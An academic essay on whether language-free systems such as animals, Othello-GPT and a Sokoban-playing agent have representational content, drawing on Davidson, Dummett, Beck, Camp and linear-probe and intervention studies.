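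Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what its training aimed at. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and we still track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a model trained to predict text can't represent truth, but it doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that the model may represent the world accurately and ask whether its states have the purpose of being accurate. The disagreement matters less to a safety team, which wants to know what the model will do and so has reason to look for states that track truth and guide plans, whether or not falsity makes those states defective.

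The appeal to feedback is also open to question, because raters may reward answers that please them. Training could then make approval the standard, with true answers favored only because raters usually approve of them. Rewarding proofs and programs that a computer can check would tie the standard more closely to truth, at least in those subjects.

Incoherence counts against ascribing a belief to a model because neither the belief nor its opposite would help predict what the model does next. This holds even if no norm of coherence applies to the model, since the argument doesn't depend on blaming the model for being incoherent.

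Using coherence as a criterion risks circularity, however. Burns and colleagues trained their probe to give coherent scores, so its coherence on the training sentences is partly a result of that training. If researchers discard every probe that gives contradictory scores, they will never find a model with contradictory beliefs. The model that used an inverse cube law of gravity in its calculations and then marked the law as false may be such a model. A probe that gave the law a score of 0.9 in both tasks would be more coherent than one whose score changed between them, but the changing score might describe the model more accurately. To tell which probe is right, researchers would have to intervene on the state that each one reads, during each task, and see whether the model's answers change.

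## Ascribing content to systems that have no language

A researcher cannot question a dog or use a truth probe on it, and can do neither with a network that has processed only the names of squares on a game board. Dummett's manifestation requirement does not apply to the dog or the network if it concerns only what speakers mean by their words, but if it concerns all propositional content, it implies that neither has any. Davidson argued, without relying on this requirement, that a creature without language has no beliefs.

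### Davidson's argument

Davidson published the argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). In Wright's (1978) summary, the thesis of the earlier essay is that a creature can have thoughts only if it can interpret the speech of others, whether or not it can speak.

Suppose a dog chases a cat up a maple and barks at the trunk. We say the dog believes the cat is up the tree. But anyone who has one belief about trees has many, such as that trees grow and have leaves, and it is unclear which of these the dog has. It is also unclear whether the dog believes the cat is up the maple or only up the tree. Davidson accepted that such descriptions are useful but did not think this made them true. Someone who knew no engineering might also find it useful to say that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane.

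Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that the worry about the maple would tie thought to language only if nothing but language could give a thought definite content, which Davidson does not show. She also questions whether all human beliefs have definite content. She finds a stronger argument in three premises:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
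3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

Wanting, hoping and fearing plausibly require some beliefs. Davidson appealed to surprise to argue that belief requires the concept of belief. If someone believes there is a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty, she is surprised, and he took this surprise to involve recognising that her belief was false. He thought that a creature unable to contrast how things are with how it took them to be would have no beliefs. He linked this contrast to language through what he called triangulation, in which two people respond to the same object and to each other. When they communicate about the object, each can learn that it may differ from how she takes it to be.

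Roskies asks how much someone must grasp to have the concept of belief. Developmental psychologists often require a child to understand that another person can hold a false belief, for example that someone who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it in its old place. On the traditional results, children pass such tests at about four. But two-year-olds tell us where they think a toy is, and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Some newer experiments suggest that infants who cannot yet talk also keep track of other people's false beliefs. If the traditional results are right, children have beliefs before they have the concept of belief, so Davidson is wrong that having beliefs requires having that concept. If the newer results are right, children have the concept before they have language, so he is wrong that the concept requires language.

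Davidson probably meant something less demanding, the understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies sees no reason why triangulation should need speech, since people can also attend to an object together by acting on it. And someone can discover an external world with another person's help only if she already treats that person as part of it. Infants also appear capable of surprise. Karen Wynn let five-month-olds watch two toys go behind a screen one after the other, then lowered the screen. The infants looked longer when there was only one toy.

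A defender can fairly answer that looking longer at an unexpected scene does not require any thought about one's own earlier belief, but the argument still fails. Surprise does not require the concept of belief if it is only a reaction to a failed expectation. If it is instead a thought about one's own belief, infants may well lack it, but then it is hard to see why every believer must be capable of it. Roskies similarly concludes that the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them.

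She accepts that language may be the best evidence of propositional attitudes, but other evidence can count. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease even though some patients never get one. Davidson himself would credit a silent person with beliefs because of how that person acts.

### Proto-thoughts

Dummett did not go as far as Davidson. He credits animals with what he calls proto-thoughts in *Origins of Analytical Philosophy*, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is based on lectures he gave in Bologna in 1987 and was published in English in 1993. People have proto-thoughts too. Someone paddling a canoe judges how fast another boat is approaching and which way to turn, usually without putting any of it into words. Dummett suggests that she does this by imagining movements within the scene she sees, and that an animal can do the same.

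Dummett holds that a proto-thought, unlike a full thought, cannot be separated from the thinker's current activity and surroundings. A canoeist can have a full thought in the middle of a river, such as remembering that she left a letter on the kitchen table. Wittgenstein made a similar point when he said that a dog may believe its master is at the door, and then asked whether it could also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. Using a sentence to describe the dog's belief attributes too much to the dog, because the words also apply in situations unrelated to what it is doing.

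The distinction may be less sharp than Dummett thought. In experiments Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, scrub jays hid worms, which spoil, and peanuts, which don't. Birds that had learned that worms spoil looked for the worms after a short delay but for the peanuts after a long one. They seemed to use information about what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, though they were still looking for food at the time.

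Proto-thoughts also offer a middle way between two positions that Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, finds equally unattractive. Davidson denied that there is genuine thought without language, whereas Paul Grice held that linguistic meaning depends on especially complex thoughts that speakers must already be capable of. Neither position makes it easy to understand how language could have developed from animals' abilities. But proto-thoughts fit awkwardly with Dummett's larger view that philosophers can explain thought only by explaining language, because if some thoughts have no words, an account of language cannot be the whole account of thought. *Dummett on the Origins of Analytical Philosophy* expresses doubt that even Frege held Dummett's view without qualification.

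### Why the sentences never quite fit

In "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), Jacob Beck treats the problem with the dog as a puzzle for people who believe that animals have real thoughts. They need to explain why no one can say exactly what the content of an animal's thought is, if it has content. Beck considers several answers and prefers the one that appeals to format, the way a state carries its content. On this view, animal thought may have a format so different from that of sentences that no sentence translates it exactly.

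Suppose a rat can distinguish eight tones from sixteen but not fifteen from sixteen, because it represents number by something like the height of a liquid in a tube. When it has heard sixteen tones, the content "there were sixteen" is too precise for its state, and "there were between thirteen and nineteen" sets sharp limits that the state lacks. We can describe the state quite well by saying how the rat's accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers, but that description doesn't give us a that-clause for the state's content.

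Elisabeth Camp argues in "Thinking with Maps" (2007) that a creature could think in a map-like format. A map that puts the fountain north of the church is wrong if the fountain is to the south, so it has truth conditions. Its parts also combine in a regular way to determine what it represents, but no part corresponds to the words "is north of". Moving the fountain's mark changes its direction and distance from everything else on the map, whereas changing a word in "the fountain is north of the church" changes only one claim. Maps are worse than sentences at representing that the fountain is either north or south of the church, or that some unspecified village has a well.

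Chalmers would specify the content of map-like states as a spatial structure, or as the set of possible situations in which they are accurate. Maps are therefore a counterexample to the view that only sentences can have truth conditions. But they don't explain what makes a mark in an animal's head stand for a fountain, because an animal's map lacks the legend that language users write for a printed one.

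### A network that has read only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other on a board of 64 squares. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then turn over. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires knowing much about who owns which discs.

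Othello-GPT, the network Li and colleagues trained, has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). It learned from 20 million games in which a program chose each move at random from the legal ones. It received only the sequence of moves, not the rules or the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

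Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The four central squares have no tokens because they hold discs from the start. One of them is e4, the square in Chalmers's example. We might describe an activation as representing that there is a black disc on e4, that "my" disc is on e4, or that e4 is not a legal move. The last is true in every position of every game, so no activation could carry information about whether it holds. A square where players can move, such as c4, would give a fairer test of that description.

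### Black discs or my discs

*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the colour of each disc from the activations but that linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. The table gives each method's lowest error rate at any layer.

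| Method | Labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest label for each square and turn | black, white, empty | 38.2% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A little algebra shows why a linear probe can succeed with the label "mine" but fail with "black". Let m be 1 if the player to move owns the disc on c4 and −1 if the opponent does, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when mt = 1. Suppose the activations contain m and t. A linear probe for "black" computes am + bt + c, which should be positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. The values for the two equal cases add up to 2c, and so do the values for the two unequal cases, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No choice of a, b and c works, whereas a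 linear probe for "mine" only has to read m.

A linear probe could still recognise the empty squares. Since roughly half the board is empty on average over a game, a probe that did this and guessed the colours would be wrong about a quarter of the time, which is close to the result in the table. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar point by comparing each probe with a simple predictor based only on which squares have discs. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.745, slightly below the simple predictor's 0.762. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986, compared with 0.803 for the simple predictor. Since the moves fully determine the board, a perfect score is 1, and the second probe closes about 93% of the gap between the simple predictor and a perfect score.

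Nanda and colleagues also used the probe's directions to change the network's activations. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the direction for "mine". They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc instead, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

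These results show that the network uses the representation internally, but they do not by themselves favour "mine" over "black" as a description of its content. Li and colleagues' method, which used probes for black and white, reduced the errors to 0.12 on the same test. When black is to move, turning a disc from white to black is the same change as turning it from "yours" to "mine", so we cannot separate the two descriptions by intervening in a single position and have to compare positions instead. The same direction stands for black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's turns, so we need only one rule to describe it in terms of "mine", but two to describe it in terms of colour. Some attention heads also attend only to every other move, as we would expect if the network sorts moves by player.

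"Mine" is still not quite right, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn and "my" therefore refers to nobody. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, call the owners "current" and "opponent", which avoids this problem. The best of these sentences is therefore "the player to move has a disc on c4". The first-person label is a small example of the "projecting our preconceptions" that Nanda and colleagues warn against.

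### The board or the legal moves

The direction for "mine" distinguishes which player owns the disc on c4, so it cannot represent only that c4 is not a legal move. No one can move to an occupied square, whoever owns the disc.

A related description is harder to rule out. A disc matters to this network only because it affects which moves are legal, so perhaps the activation represents that c4 is a square against which the player to move can trap discs. The player to move has a disc on exactly those squares, so the two descriptions would give a probe identical labels, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals.

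Some experiments seem to favour a description in terms of moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several networks on Othello and studied what the networks then learned easily. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They conclude that the network was often recovering only as much of the board as it needed to work out the legal moves.

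In another test they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a small number of labelled games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, no better than one without that training, which scored 0.708. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves.

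Other work from 2025 supports the claim that models trained on Othello moves represent the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and matched their internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* removed the directions found by the board probe and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels, so there was no second linear copy of the board.

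The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Vafa and colleagues measured how networks generalise when they are taught a new task. A network might represent the board while predicting moves and still learn more easily from other features when it is trained on random labels from a few examples. Dummett's distinction between asking speakers and teaching them applies here, since an answer given after further training is weaker evidence about the state before that training.

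Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often settled on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. Interventions on the network's representation of the board still worked in this part of the game, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. So the network seems to use this representation throughout the game but to have other ways of finding legal moves when few squares are left.

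A probe can find the same information in two networks when only one of them uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) examined smaller versions of the network. A probe could read the board from the activations of a one-layer version, but changing the board in those activations did not affect the network's moves in the expected way. A four-layer version did use the board. The activations of both versions carried information about c4, but only the four-layer version's use of the board gives us a reason to say that it represents something about c4.

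### A sentence or a map

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee and colleagues asked whether these are separate items or share a structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. For each position, it also turns the activation into a matrix B, and it scores the combination of square s and label c as

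score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear one, and interventions based on it worked almost perfectly. The formula resembles a simple sentence, with the square as subject and the owner as predicate. But the vectors for the squares also resemble a map. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. Distances between squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

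Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself uses this form. They had to build the distinction between squares and owners into their probe before it could find either. Given these results, a reader who sees simple sentences in the network and one who sees a map have little reason to disagree about what it will do next. The choice between sentence and map may therefore not matter much for this network, although it was the central difficulty in the rat's case.

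### An agent with a plan

Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so nothing it represents is much like a desire or an intention. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to solve Sokoban puzzles from reward alone, over 250 million steps. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent sees a grid of symbols and moves up, down, left or right.

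The researchers trained a small linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another probe predicted the agent's own route. Both did far better than probes given only the puzzle. Across the whole grid, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the paths improved. In some puzzles the agent seemed to start with a shorter route, detect that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one.

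The researchers then designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route in 90–99% of cases when they altered its own path, and in 56–81% when they altered a box's. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases respectively, though the results varied widely between trials.

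These interventions also give some evidence about the attitude, that is, whether the state is a plan or a forecast of the agent's behaviour. The probes' labels came from what the agent did later, so the probes might have been detecting a forecast. But altering a forecast would only make it wrong, whereas the agent usually acted to make the altered state come true, as it would if the state were an intention. A language-based criterion would have required the agent to say what it was going to do, but the agent has no language.

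Dummett's description of proto-thoughts fits this agent well. Its plans concern movements within the scene in front of it, and there is no evidence that it can think about one puzzle while solving another. However, it can plan before it acts, rather than only steer from moment to moment.

### Where the criterion fails

A follower of Dummett can say that the manifestation requirement is about understanding words and so doesn't apply to a system that has none. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between "black" and "the player to move", even though the experiments can distinguish the two.

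If the constitutive reading is extended to all content, it implies that Othello-GPT represents nothing about the board. This is hard to accept, because researchers can change an activation, work out from the rules of Othello which moves would be legal if the corresponding sentence were true, and find that the network predicts almost exactly those moves. Describing this as the effect of one vector on another would not let us predict what happens in a position nobody has tried, for the same reason that saying "some state is involved" did not let us predict how Ann would understand a new predicate.

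If moves in a game count as a kind of use, we need not deny that the internal states of a game-playing network have content. But the criterion would then no longer be about language, and moves alone would not show whether the network tracks the board or relies on many separate rules of thumb for legal moves. To find out, researchers had to look at how the network uses its internal states.

Describing the activations in words would not remove the difficulty. The verbalizable workspace that Dawlah and colleagues tested consists of directions for words that the model can produce. A similar workspace in Othello-GPT could contain only the names of 60 squares, not the name of e4 or any word for a disc or an owner. Researchers could instead train a separate language model to describe Othello-GPT's activations in sentences such as "the player to move has a disc on c4", but they would have to choose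 those sentences for its training data. If they chose "black has a disc on c4" instead, it would write about black discs.

### Whether anything fixes the sentence

The best reply for a defender of the linguistic criterion is that, with Othello-GPT, the researcher supplies every word. If a speaker says "c4", we can ask her to point to it, and others can correct her if she gets it wrong. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the network's dependence on the researcher explicit. It lists the convention that assigns each token to a square as one of the principles that connect the network with the game.

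The symmetry of the board makes the reply stronger. If we rotate an Othello board by 180 degrees, c4 and f5 change places, the starting position looks the same, and every legal game is still legal. A program chose the training moves at random, so each game was exactly as likely as its rotated counterpart, and no statistical pattern in the games could show whether the token we call "c4" stands for c4 or f5. This is the same problem as the permutation that exchanged Rome and Oslo, but causal history helps even less here, because the games came from a program and there may never have been a physical board to check.

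The defender is right about which square the token names, but some of the content is still fixed. Rotating the board changes all the labels together and leaves every prediction the same. Replacing "the player to move has a disc there" with "there is a black disc there" changes the predictions, because a direction that stood for black would have the same effect on both players' turns, and this one doesn't. The experiments rule out some sentences and leave a family of others that differ only in how we label the board. Language use also leaves a family of interpretations, although shared practices of pointing and correction make it smaller.

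### Using sentences to measure states

One response is to deny that these systems have content and treat the that-clauses as a convenience. Another is to ascribe content that isn't shaped like a sentence, like that of Camp's maps. A third, which Robert Matthews develops in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), compares ascribing an attitude to measuring a physical quantity.

When we say that a bag weighs seven kilograms, we use a number to pick out its weight. The number is not inside the bag, and only some facts about the number carry over to the bag. Seven is greater than six, so the bag weighs more than a six-kilogram one, but the fact that seven is prime implies nothing about the bag. On the measurement view, we similarly use the sentence "the player to move has a disc on c4" to pick out a state of the network. The facts that carry over include which other states it excludes, which moves it makes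 legal, and what would make it wrong. The English word "player" also suggests someone who wants to win, but that idea does not carry over.

This view fits the evidence well. It allows more than one scale, so a researcher may describe the board in terms of black and white if she also keeps track of whose turn it is. It also explains why "mine" and "yours" are more convenient: with them, simple addition produces the right change on either player's turn. The view is compatible with the proposal about maps, because one can use sentences to measure a map-like state, although they will always leave part of it out, as Beck's puzzle leads us to expect.

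But someone who denies that the network has content could accept all of this as a useful way of talking. To answer this objection, the measurement view needs a standard by which the state itself can be wrong, not merely differ from an interpreter's chosen sentence. Othello-GPT's training partly supplies one. If the network wrongly represents the owner of the disc on c4, it may predict illegal moves, and training penalised predictions that did not match the games. Late in a game, however, some discs no longer affect any legal move. If a probe reads one of those discs incorrectly, the interpreter can call the network mistaken, but nothing in its training counted that as a mistake. It seems better to say that the network's state has content only about the discs that matter to its task, and that no sentence about the other discs is right or wrong as a description of what it represents.
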